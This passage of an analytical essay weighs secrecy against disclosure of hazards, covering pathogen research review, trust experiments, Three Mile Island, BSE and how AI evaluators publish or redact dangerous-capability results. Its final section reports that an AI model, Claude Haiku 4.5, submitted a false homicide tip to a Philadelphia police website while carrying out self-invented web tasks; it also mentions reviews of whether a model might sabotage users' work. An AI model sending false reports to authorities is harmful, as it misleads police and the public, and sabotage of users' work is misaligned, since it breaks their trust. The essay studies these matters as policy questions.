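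The board had to judge whether terrorists could use the papers, which depends partly on what terrorists want and are able to do, and partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists acquire in a laboratory and seldom write down. Board members talked to Fouchier and Kawaoka but did not visit their laboratories or interview the research teams in depth, so they were poorly placed to judge how hard it would be for someone else to repeat the experiments. Vogel gives an earlier example in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal. People with free access to the materials and written instructions for a 2002 poliovirus experiment still failed to repeat it without the hands-on skill.

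Inviting intelligence analysts earlier would probably have filled only part of this gap. Vogel herself says their agencies also concentrated on technical questions. A group of outside biologists had advised them since 2006, but she found no sign that it included historians or social scientists who study how laboratories work. Some security officials were already involved. In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, notes that White House national security staff had seen the manuscripts and raised the concerns that led to the review. Nobody knows whether the analysts would have changed the board's advice.

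Ehrlich thought the confidentiality was necessary but described the problems it caused. The board and its working group spent hundreds of hours in closed meetings. Some leaks misrepresented the discussions, and members couldn't correct the errors without breaking their promise of secrecy, so the board lost credibility. Ehrlich proposed replacing the board with an independent commission that would have its own budget, access to security information, and members nominated by the intelligence agencies and others.

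The government later consulted much more widely. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how the review after the 2014 funding pause included two international symposia, a contractor's analysis of risks and benefits, and public comment. This debate could be held in public because it concerned rules for a type of research and did not depend on the details of an unpublished experiment.

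### Keeping the trust of industry and foreign governments

People sometimes stay silent to protect a working relationship. Expert 8 said that officials usually avoid accusing a country of having a biological weapons programme because they want to work with it later, not because the accusation would help an attacker. Companies can also withdraw cooperation, and in the milk case the FDA could not order the security measures it wanted. Lewis feared that public missteps by effective altruists would alienate people whose support they needed, since good ideas in biosecurity usually succeed by winning over the existing experts.

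Trust also matters between individuals. Expert 7 often thinks secrecy does more harm than good, but keeps other people's secrets anyway because being cooperative and trustworthy is important in the field. Expert 10 warned that people who discuss outlandish disasters without enough tact can lose credibility that is hard to regain.

But restraint can damage trust when one country appears to decide for everyone. After the US board advised against publishing the H5N1 papers in full, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. The board's chair had said that the board did not intend to keep the details from people who needed them or to let the United States dominate a global issue, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

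The board had no practical way to keep that promise, because nobody had set up a system for sharing the details selectively. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to take on the job. Foreign health officials might have accepted the redactions more readily if they had known how to get the missing pages.

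## Experiments and surveys on how the public reacts

Experts who keep quiet about a weakness often say they want to avoid alarming people or losing their trust. Alarm, trust and behavior are separate outcomes. Someone who hears about a danger may think it is more serious than before, trust the agency more for admitting it, and carry on as usual. Silence can keep perceived risk low for a time and then damage trust when it ends.

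*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,034 British adults read one of two texts about building a new nuclear power plant. One made the government's case for the plant. The other also covered the drawbacks, the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. Readers rated the balanced text more trustworthy (4.92 out of 7, against 4.70), but the one-sided text produced more support for the plant. The researchers hadn't asked about support beforehand, so they couldn't tell whether the one-sided text had raised it or the balanced text had lowered it.

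Psychologists usually report such a gap as an effect size, d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Here d was 0.17, which is small. At a slightly larger d of 0.2, a random reader of the balanced text would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other text about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts made no difference to ratings.

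In a parallel experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, 1,959 unvaccinated adults trusted the balanced and one-sided texts about equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated whichever they read. In both experiments, the balanced text did better among people who already had doubts. Only the roughly 14% of the vaccine sample who were keenest on vaccination trusted the one-sided text slightly more.

### Admitting a vaccine's drawbacks

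Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, compared open and vague messages about a hypothetical vaccine in experiments on more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Some participants read that the vaccine was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine, and others read only that it was "sufficiently effective" or had "acceptable" side effects.

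Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't raise willingness either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, a later paper by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, describes the open message as reducing willingness barely more than the vague one. Petersen argued in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that officials can answer the reasons people have for hesitating after an honest account, whereas vagueness makes people suspect that someone is misleading them.

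The experiment compares two kinds of message and doesn't test silence, though the vague message resembles what a company says when a journalist asks about a flaw it would rather not discuss. If the results carry over to that situation, the company gains little by being evasive once the question is public. The results don't show what would have happened if nobody had asked.

Survey results are less clear-cut than those from experiments. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and 61% of those, or about one in five of the whole sample, felt that key information had been missing. However, people aren't always good at explaining their own opinions, and sceptics may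 be drawn to the explanation that information was hidden.

When 17 European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 because of rare blood clots, millions of people learned of a possibly fatal side effect within days. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* used a survey that was under way at the time and covered over 35,000 people in 28 countries. Hesitancy was already growing, and the controversy added relatively little to it. Trust in the relevant institutions, however, gradually declined.

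### Saying how uncertain a fact is

Experts may also stay silent because they are unsure and fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

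The table gives the effect sizes pooled across the four experiments, compared with stating the number alone.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range barely reduced trust in the people responsible for the figures. The vague sentence reduced it more, but still only slightly. The width of the range made surprisingly little difference, perhaps because readers could not judge what counts as wide. Prior opinions about immigration affected how much people trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

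Van der Bles and her colleagues then included a range with the unemployment figure in a real article on the BBC News website and surveyed 1,531 readers. The range did not reduce trust in the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Communicating uncertainty may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in its source.

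Uncertainty can be overstated, however. In 2025 the CDC changed its information on vaccines and autism. Instead of saying there was no link, it now emphasised that nobody could rule one out. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. The new text made vaccines seem riskier and reduced willingness to be vaccinated and trust in the agency. Unlike the earlier studies, which had described real uncertainty accurately, the new CDC text suggested doubt where the evidence was fairly clear.

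These results complicate announcing a vulnerability while withholding its details, because "We have found something serious but can't tell you more" is closer to the vague sentence than to the numerical range. Experts can often add numbers that don't help an attacker, such as the share of devices affected or the date of the patch. It is a reasonable guess that such figures would help, but these experiments didn't test security warnings.

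### When a confident claim turns out wrong

The studies so far measure the reaction to a single message. Testing what happens when silence ends requires two, an earlier message and a later one. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) came closest to doing this in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective. The rest heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

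The two groups trusted the representative equally at first, so the confident version had not increased trust. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among those who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34). Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. Giving a range reduced these losses somewhat, even though 40% was outside it. But the confident announcement also promised more, including an end to restrictions, so the single figure may not explain the whole difference.

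In December 2020, Stedtnitz and her colleagues ran an experiment with 2,165 people in Britain. Participants saw an estimate of either a vaccine's effectiveness or its side effects. The estimate was the same for everyone given that topic, but only some saw a range around it. All of them later saw an update at the bad end of that range. Giving the range at the start did not reduce willingness to take the vaccine. After the disappointing news about effectiveness, people who had seen the range were more willing to take the vaccine than those who hadn't. For side effects, the difference was not quite statistically significant, possibly because a rise from 2 to 6 cases in 10,000 seemed small to people.

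Both experiments are about overconfidence, which is milder than concealment. Participants had no reason to think that anyone had known the true figure and hidden it. A real cover-up would probably reduce trust more, but neither study shows how much more. Both also presented in one sitting what would normally take months or years.

### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic gave the best-known reason to expect a heavy penalty. He argued that people who object to official risk assessments are neither ignorant nor irrational, and that distrust is central to these conflicts. He asked 103 students how much each of 45 imaginary news events would change their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant. Bad news, such as officials falsifying records, had far more effect than good news. The only favourable event with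 a large effect was the creation of a local board with legal power to shut the plant down.

Slovic gave several reasons for this asymmetry. Bad events are visible and happen at a definite time, while safe operation is mostly an absence of events. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Distrust sustains itself, because people who distrust an organisation avoid it or assume the worst about what it does.

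In later tests, the asymmetry held but depended on the subject and on people's earlier opinions. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reported two surveys, about nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's reactions depended on their existing trust as well as the type of news. People may dismiss a report that conflicts with their existing trust or distrust of an industry. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception*, a review, argues that Slovic found such a strong effect partly because he chose nuclear power, which much of the public already found unacceptable. It also cites a distinction between trust based on shared values, which is fairly resilient, and confidence based on performance, which one failure can destroy.

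Even when being caught hiding a flaw damages trust much more than admitting it, disclosure isn't always better for the institution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting a flaw lowers trust in an agency by 1 point and being caught hiding it lowers trust by 5. Silence then reduces trust less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. An official who expects the files to stay closed for 50 years may well think the chance is that low.

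### Secret information looks better

Secrecy can increase an institution's influence. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, they rated government documents as better when the documents were secret. In the third, they judged other people's decisions more favourably when those decisions rested on secret information.

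In one experiment, which Van Boven and Judd described in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, participants read two real policy papers from 1995 about whether to intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. One paper was from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council. The government had released both under the Freedom of Information Act, so the researchers could present the same text as secret or public.

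According to the blog Sources and Methods (2013), the researchers acknowledge that secret information is sometimes better, particularly where an opponent is involved. Preferring it becomes a problem when people accept the label "secret" in place of evidence. An expert who hints at alarming knowledge that can't be shared may get more deference than one who shows the data. This fits the complaint of the anonymous biosecurity expert who thought that a few people had gained too much power this way.

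People also care why something is secret. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* gave survey participants different official reasons for negotiating in private. They generally disliked the secrecy, but accepted it more readily if the stated reason was to improve the chances of agreement or protect sensitive information than if it was to avoid criticism at home. Governments can also benefit from revealing secrets selectively. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that unattributed comments by officials can raise support for military action, because people infer that the action is succeeding.

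Together, these results give institutions a reason to cite security whenever they stay silent. The public tolerates silence more when the stated reason is security than when it is avoiding embarrassment, and usually can't check whether that reason is true.

### The fear of panic

Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s. Enrico Quarantelli, one of the first, concluded that panic, meaning headlong flight without regard for others, is rare, though officials often defend silence by saying that the public would panic. Panic tends to happen when people believe they are about to be trapped. More often, people in disasters look for information, help those around them and leave too slowly. In the World Trade Center in 2001, more than 99% of the people below the floors that the planes hit got out, mostly in an orderly way.

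An accidental experiment in Sweden bears more directly on disclosure. In November 1973, Swedish radio broadcast a fictional news programme about a disaster at the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which had not yet opened. Newspapers reported mass panic, but sociologists who interviewed local people found that while many listeners had believed the programme and been frightened, hardly any had fled. Typical reactions were telephoning relatives or closing the windows.

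Disclosure is dangerous when people gain by acting before everyone else and their haste makes the problem worse, as in a bank run. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion, and the next day customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Regulators closed it on 10 March. Each depositor had good reason to hurry, because the last to withdraw might have had to wait for their money. Most software flaws, reactor faults and weaknesses in DNA screening don't work this way, though an announcement that made everyone rush to buy a scarce drug might.

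The usual examples of public overreaction are weaker than their reputation suggests. After the Alar scare of 1989, which the dairy industry cited as a warning, apple growers said they had lost more than $100 million. But the US Environmental Protection Agency also considered Alar a cancer risk, estimating about 45 extra cases per million people exposed over a lifetime. The campaigners behind the television report that set off the scare estimated about 240 per million for young children. Buying other fruit for a few weeks was a cheap precaution for a family, though expensive for growers, including those who had never used Alar.

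The publicity also seems to have sped up a repair. The agency had first proposed a ban in 1985 but dropped it after its scientific advisers criticised the evidence. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar for food use in the United States in June 1989, about four months after the broadcast. The agency had already announced new plans for a ban that February, so the withdrawal can't be attributed to the broadcast alone.

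The drop in air travel after 11 September 2001 is a better example of a harmful reaction. Many Americans drove instead of flying, and driving is more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, and later put the total for a year at about 1,500. Other researchers dispute how much of the increase came from people avoiding planes. People were reacting to an attack they had watched on television, which no official could have kept quiet. The example supports telling people how the alternatives compare, which is hard to do without discussing the risk.

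Alarm can still grow as news spreads. When people pass a balanced account of a dreaded risk along a chain, each retelling tends to contain more of the bad news and less of the good. This is a reason to make an authoritative account available early, because if experts stay silent, people have only the retellings to rely on.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and operators had mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the company that made the Three Mile Island reactor warned in February 1978 that operators needed new instructions. The company had not sent them out when the same combination of faults occurred in Pennsylvania 13 months later.

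Public information during the accident was confused. On the first morning, the state's lieutenant governor said that everything was under control. That afternoon he told reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had led officials to believe. Two days later, federal staff misunderstood a radiation reading taken directly above the plant and recommended an evacuation. The governor instead advised only pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, experts at the nuclear regulator, the NRC, disagreed about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor could explode, and the disagreement reached the news. The bubble could not explode because there was not enough oxygen.

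During the Three Mile Island accident, the governor's advice to leave covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left, roughly two-fifths of everyone within 15 miles. They went in an orderly way, mostly to friends and relatives, and most were home within days. In a survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a large majority of those who left gave confusing information as one of their reasons. Residents also found the governor and the NRC much more useful sources than the company that ran the plant. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the radiation had been too low to cause a detectable number of cancers and that the main effect on health was mental distress.

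People left the area around Three Mile Island because officials contradicted one another, and leaving was sensible given what anyone knew that weekend. Their departure therefore doesn't prove that disclosure frightens people unnecessarily. The commission that investigated the accident found no systematic cover-up, and it found that news reports contained more reassuring statements than alarming ones. The confusion eased once Harold Denton of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission became the main spokesman. The silence inside the reactor's manufacturer did more damage, because the operators could have acted on its engineer's warning if they had received it.

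### British reassurance about BSE

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that British government vets identified in cattle in late 1986. For the first half of 1987, the veterinary service restricted what its staff could say about it, partly because it was concerned about exports. The official inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, concluded in 2000 that openness would have led vets to report more cases and given officials better information sooner.

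The government banned the suspected cattle feed in 1988 and kept the riskiest organs out of human food from 1989. But it told the public that beef was safe, and in May 1990 the agriculture minister offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 ministers announced that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, probably caught from BSE. Beef sales fell sharply and the European Union banned British beef exports. The human disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

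The inquiry found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk to people was remote. The government had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry judged that its "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". People felt betrayed in 1996, and official statements about other risks also lost credibility. Batteux and her colleagues later produced the same pattern on a small scale, with a confident message followed by a contradiction.

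Reassuring the public that beef was safe also weakened the precautions against BSE. The inquiry found that officials had failed to convey the possible risk to humans even to those who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who had heard that beef was safe had little reason to be meticulous about removing a spinal cord. Like the Chernobyl operators, these workers had a safety rule without the reason for it. Unannounced inspections in 1995 found that many slaughterhouses were breaking the rules.

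Much of the dangerous exposure probably occurred in the 1980s, before the precautions and partly before anyone had recognised the disease, so the 178 deaths do not measure the harm done by reassurance. Franker warnings might have prevented some later infections, but the inquiry could not count them.

### From food and vaccines to hidden flaws

Nobody seems to have tested how people react to secrecy about AI by telling some of them, but not others, that a company withheld a model or a dangerous test result. The closest recent work is a set of three survey experiments on ordinary warnings, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading that AI might threaten human existence made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against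 the fear that discussing one danger makes people less concerned about others, but the experiments did not test reactions to secrecy. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview would have been a good opportunity to study whether people found such restraint reassuring, alarming or self-serving.

The findings on trust probably apply fairly well to software flaws, because people who learn that officials gave false reassurance have much the same grievance whether the subject was beef or software. But people accept secrecy more readily when it protects sensitive information, so a security agency may lose less trust than a food ministry, provided the danger of misuse was real and the silence ended when a fix was available.

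Findings about behaviour apply less well to flaws that people can't act on directly. People can decline a vaccine after hearing about its side effects, or update a phone after hearing about a flaw in it. A resident who hears that a DNA company's screening is weak can do almost nothing except write to a politician. For such flaws the useful measure is support for spending or regulation, which few of these experiments recorded. In Kerr's nuclear study, which did record it, openness increased trust but produced less support for the government's plan.

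The largest difference between security flaws and risks such as vaccine side effects or BSE is that attackers can use published information about a flaw, so publishing it can increase the danger. Telling people about a vaccine's side effects doesn't make them more common, and announcing BSE did not infect more cattle. The experiments therefore don't weaken the case for withholding an attack method. They do weaken another argument for silence, that ordinary people can't cope with hearing that a weakness exists, how serious it is and what someone is doing about it.

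## What AI evaluators now publish and withhold

An AI company that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon can usually publish the score without helping anyone make one. It is harder to decide what to do with the test questions, the model's answers and the techniques that produced them. Industry groups, researchers and governments have written guidance on this since early 2025. Companies still publish less than most of that guidance recommends, and the details they leave out include some that would not help an attacker.

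### Who tests and who controls publication

The companies that build AI models run most dangerous-capability evaluations themselves. They normally summarise these evaluations in a model report, also called a system card, when they release a model. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also run tests, as do outside groups such as SecureBio, which specialises in biology, and METR, a nonprofit that studies what advanced models can do.

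A company decides what goes into its own model report. An outside tester depends on the company for access and often needs its permission to publish. The terms can differ between assessments, even when the company and tester are the same. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. For two assessments that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

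Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Governments can also restrict publication. The classified benchmarks that President Trump ordered in 2026 may produce results that only officials and the companies involved ever see.

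### What a full report would contain

The most basic item evaluators can publish is the result, such as a score of 70% on questions about laboratory work. The score means little without the threshold at which evaluators would conclude that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability. Seeing the test questions helps readers judge whether the test measures anything an attacker would need.

Evaluators also have to draw out, or elicit, what a model can do. They may try many prompts, give it tools, retrain it or look for ways around its safeguards. A capable model can look harmless if they do this badly, but attackers may be able to copy the methods that work. Transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote, let outsiders check the grading, but a transcript of a correct answer about a pathogen may provide the help that the test was meant to detect.

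### Three sets of advice

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, divides information about these evaluations by audience. The forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under its tiers, the public would see a study's research question, general method, main findings and limitations. Trusted governments, researchers and other developers would also see detailed methods and full descriptions of how an attack might happen. Only people who need to know about a model's specific weaknesses, such as its developer, would be told about them until someone fixes them or a set period passes, for example 12 months.

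The forum normally treats main findings as public, but it says a finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat or a weakness in a model that people could exploit. Some of the experts it consulted wanted more openness than usual when a company claims that its model lacks a capability, because outsiders need to be able to check safety claims.

This exception could reveal part of what it is meant to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of tests find a dangerous capability, and that companies withhold details of 80% of those tests but only 2% of the others. A reader who sees that details are missing can then infer an 82% chance that the test found a dangerous capability. If companies instead withhold details of 40% of the other tests, for commercial reasons, the chance falls to 18%. Routine commercial secrecy therefore makes it harder for attackers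 and everyone else to tell which omissions conceal a dangerous capability. Georgy Flerov drew this kind of inference in 1942 when papers on fission disappeared from American journals.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts and, in August 2025, proposed a more detailed reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting results from chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A company should report, for example, how many questions there were, how human experts scored, and which results would rule a capability in or out. Its report can earn full, half or no credit on each criterion. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so an honest account of a bad test or a dangerous model could get full marks.

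STREAM deals with hazardous details through redaction and attestation. One redacted sample question asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous, with the pathogen's name and the property to be enhanced blacked out. The sample answer shows that about 600 words of laboratory procedure are missing. A reader can see how demanding the task is but can't follow the instructions. For attestation, a company shows the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the model report. The company then loses no credit for leaving the details out.

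In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the Canadian industry department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends openness by default. It lists three things to withhold: dangerous test data, techniques for defeating safeguards, and test questions that future models might learn from. If a company trains its next model on published test questions, the model may do well without having the skill the test was meant to measure, so ISED suggests withholding a large share of the questions even when they are harmless.

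The table compares the three sets of advice.

| Part of a report | Frontier Model Forum | McCaslin and colleagues | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Public, unless it confirms a specific new threat or an exploitable weakness | Public, with the uncertainty and a comparison such as expert scores | Public, with the uncertainty |
| Threshold | General level of risk is public | Public, preferably set before the test | No specific advice |
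| Test questions | Public examples without hazardous details | At least one example, redacted if necessary | A description, possibly with invented examples |
| Elicitation method | Details for trusted networks only | Public in detail, except for hazardous parts that an independent body has seen | Settings are public, techniques for defeating safeguards are not |
| Model's answers | No separate category | One sample answer, redacted if necessary | Nothing public that would help people misuse the model |

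All three would publish the main result of an ordinary test and withhold working attack methods from the public. They disagree most about elicitation. The forum reports that many experts wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, but there wasn't enough agreement to recommend it. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the number of hours spent or the general approach, though readers couldn't judge the quality of the elicitation from the hours alone.

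The forum and ISED also have different defaults. The forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that this won't create a hazard, while ISED expects evaluators to publish unless they have a reason not to. If nobody can estimate how much a detail would help an attacker, evaluators would withhold it under the forum's rule and publish it under ISED's. The groups' interests may have influenced these choices. The forum's members are companies with trade secrets to protect, and several people who wrote STREAM work for outside evaluators, which would gain influence if attestation became normal.

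### How much companies actually report

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available. None included an example question from its chemical and biological benchmarks, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

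Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues summarised, 16 were at least partly met in one or more reports, but nobody met them consistently. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied to one of its tests and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19.

Security concerns may explain some of the gaps in what evaluators publish, but not all. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other published work and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Their comparison makes the model look more worrying and could conceivably attract an attacker's attention, but the expert scores were already public.

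A choice of test format can also hide a change in capability. OpenAI tested its models on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, where they had to pick one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader who saw only that result could easily have concluded that the new model was no more capable. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format in which models had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. This was not concealment, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended format only afterwards.

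Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts, plan a project or give detailed instructions. A single redacted example question might have settled this. Publishing one was possible, since OpenAI had published redacted examples in 2024.

This comparison covers only three reports, all published before STREAM existed. The researchers had also helped write the standard, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

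*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered more companies in less depth, scoring 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics from training data to whistleblower protection. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both evaluated risks before releasing their main model and reported the results at release. IBM was the only one to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

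Google is not among the four, even though Reed and colleagues had chosen its report as one of the most detailed. A company can publish a lot about its tests and still miss this indicator, for example if the results appear late, so a company that isn't on the list may still have run tests.

The companies' average overall transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of this decline occurred because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies that tend to disclose little. They found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities. They suggest that risks get less attention because good capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could become evidence in a lawsuit.

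They also tested whether security requires silence. Eight companies described their protections against model theft in enough detail to meet the index's standard. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Even cautious companies apparently consider it safe to publish a general account of a precaution.

### METR and the missing evidence

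In 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny describes in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This matters because if AI models help build their successors, capabilities could advance faster than safety research or regulation. METR spent 11 weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, conducting about 15 interviews and studying internal data. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models.

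METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

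Readers can check only part of the case. METR published an analysis of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The analysis put the growth rate at 1.9 times its earlier level, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. The public figures are therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the growth rate. The redacted evidence presumably helped METR settle on about two, and outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter, but other researchers could have proposed interpretations that METR missed.

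This is partial silence about a hazard. Anthropic had the evidence and chose not to publish it, but it let METR report the acceleration and its estimated size and describe the important gaps, which is far more than Americans learned about the bomb at Goldsboro.

Anthropic's stated reason combines safety with commercial advantage. Helping other developers move faster could increase the danger and would also reduce Anthropic's lead. An earlier case suggests that commercial reasons are common, though it is too small to establish a pattern. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic had labelled four intellectual property and one public safety. The two reasons can overlap, since information that is valuable to a rival can also be dangerous.

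Two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how withholding details can change a reader's impression. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. It is hard to see how disclosing this would have helped a competitor.

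The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Outside review can still make a company's reasoning more accountable, even when the evidence stays private. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. One problem, which readers could not have known about from Anthropic's conclusion alone, was a survey about the use of AI models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

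In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that review by a few trusted outsiders is enough, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether advanced AI might escape human control. An accountant can audit a company privately because accountants broadly agree on what good accounts look like. AI evaluators have no comparable standards, and Cotra thinks they can't develop them by relying on judgements that others can't examine. This is a good argument for publishing methods and the reasoning behind a conclusion, but a weaker one for publishing details that someone could follow to make a pathogen or speed up AI development.

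### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it doesn't seem to have diverted any detectives.

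Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of the 81-day delay, so only the last part was silence about a known problem. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. At least 62 days therefore passed before Anthropic knew, which leaves less than three weeks in which it could have told the police but had not. The company may have spent some of that time finding out what else the model had done.

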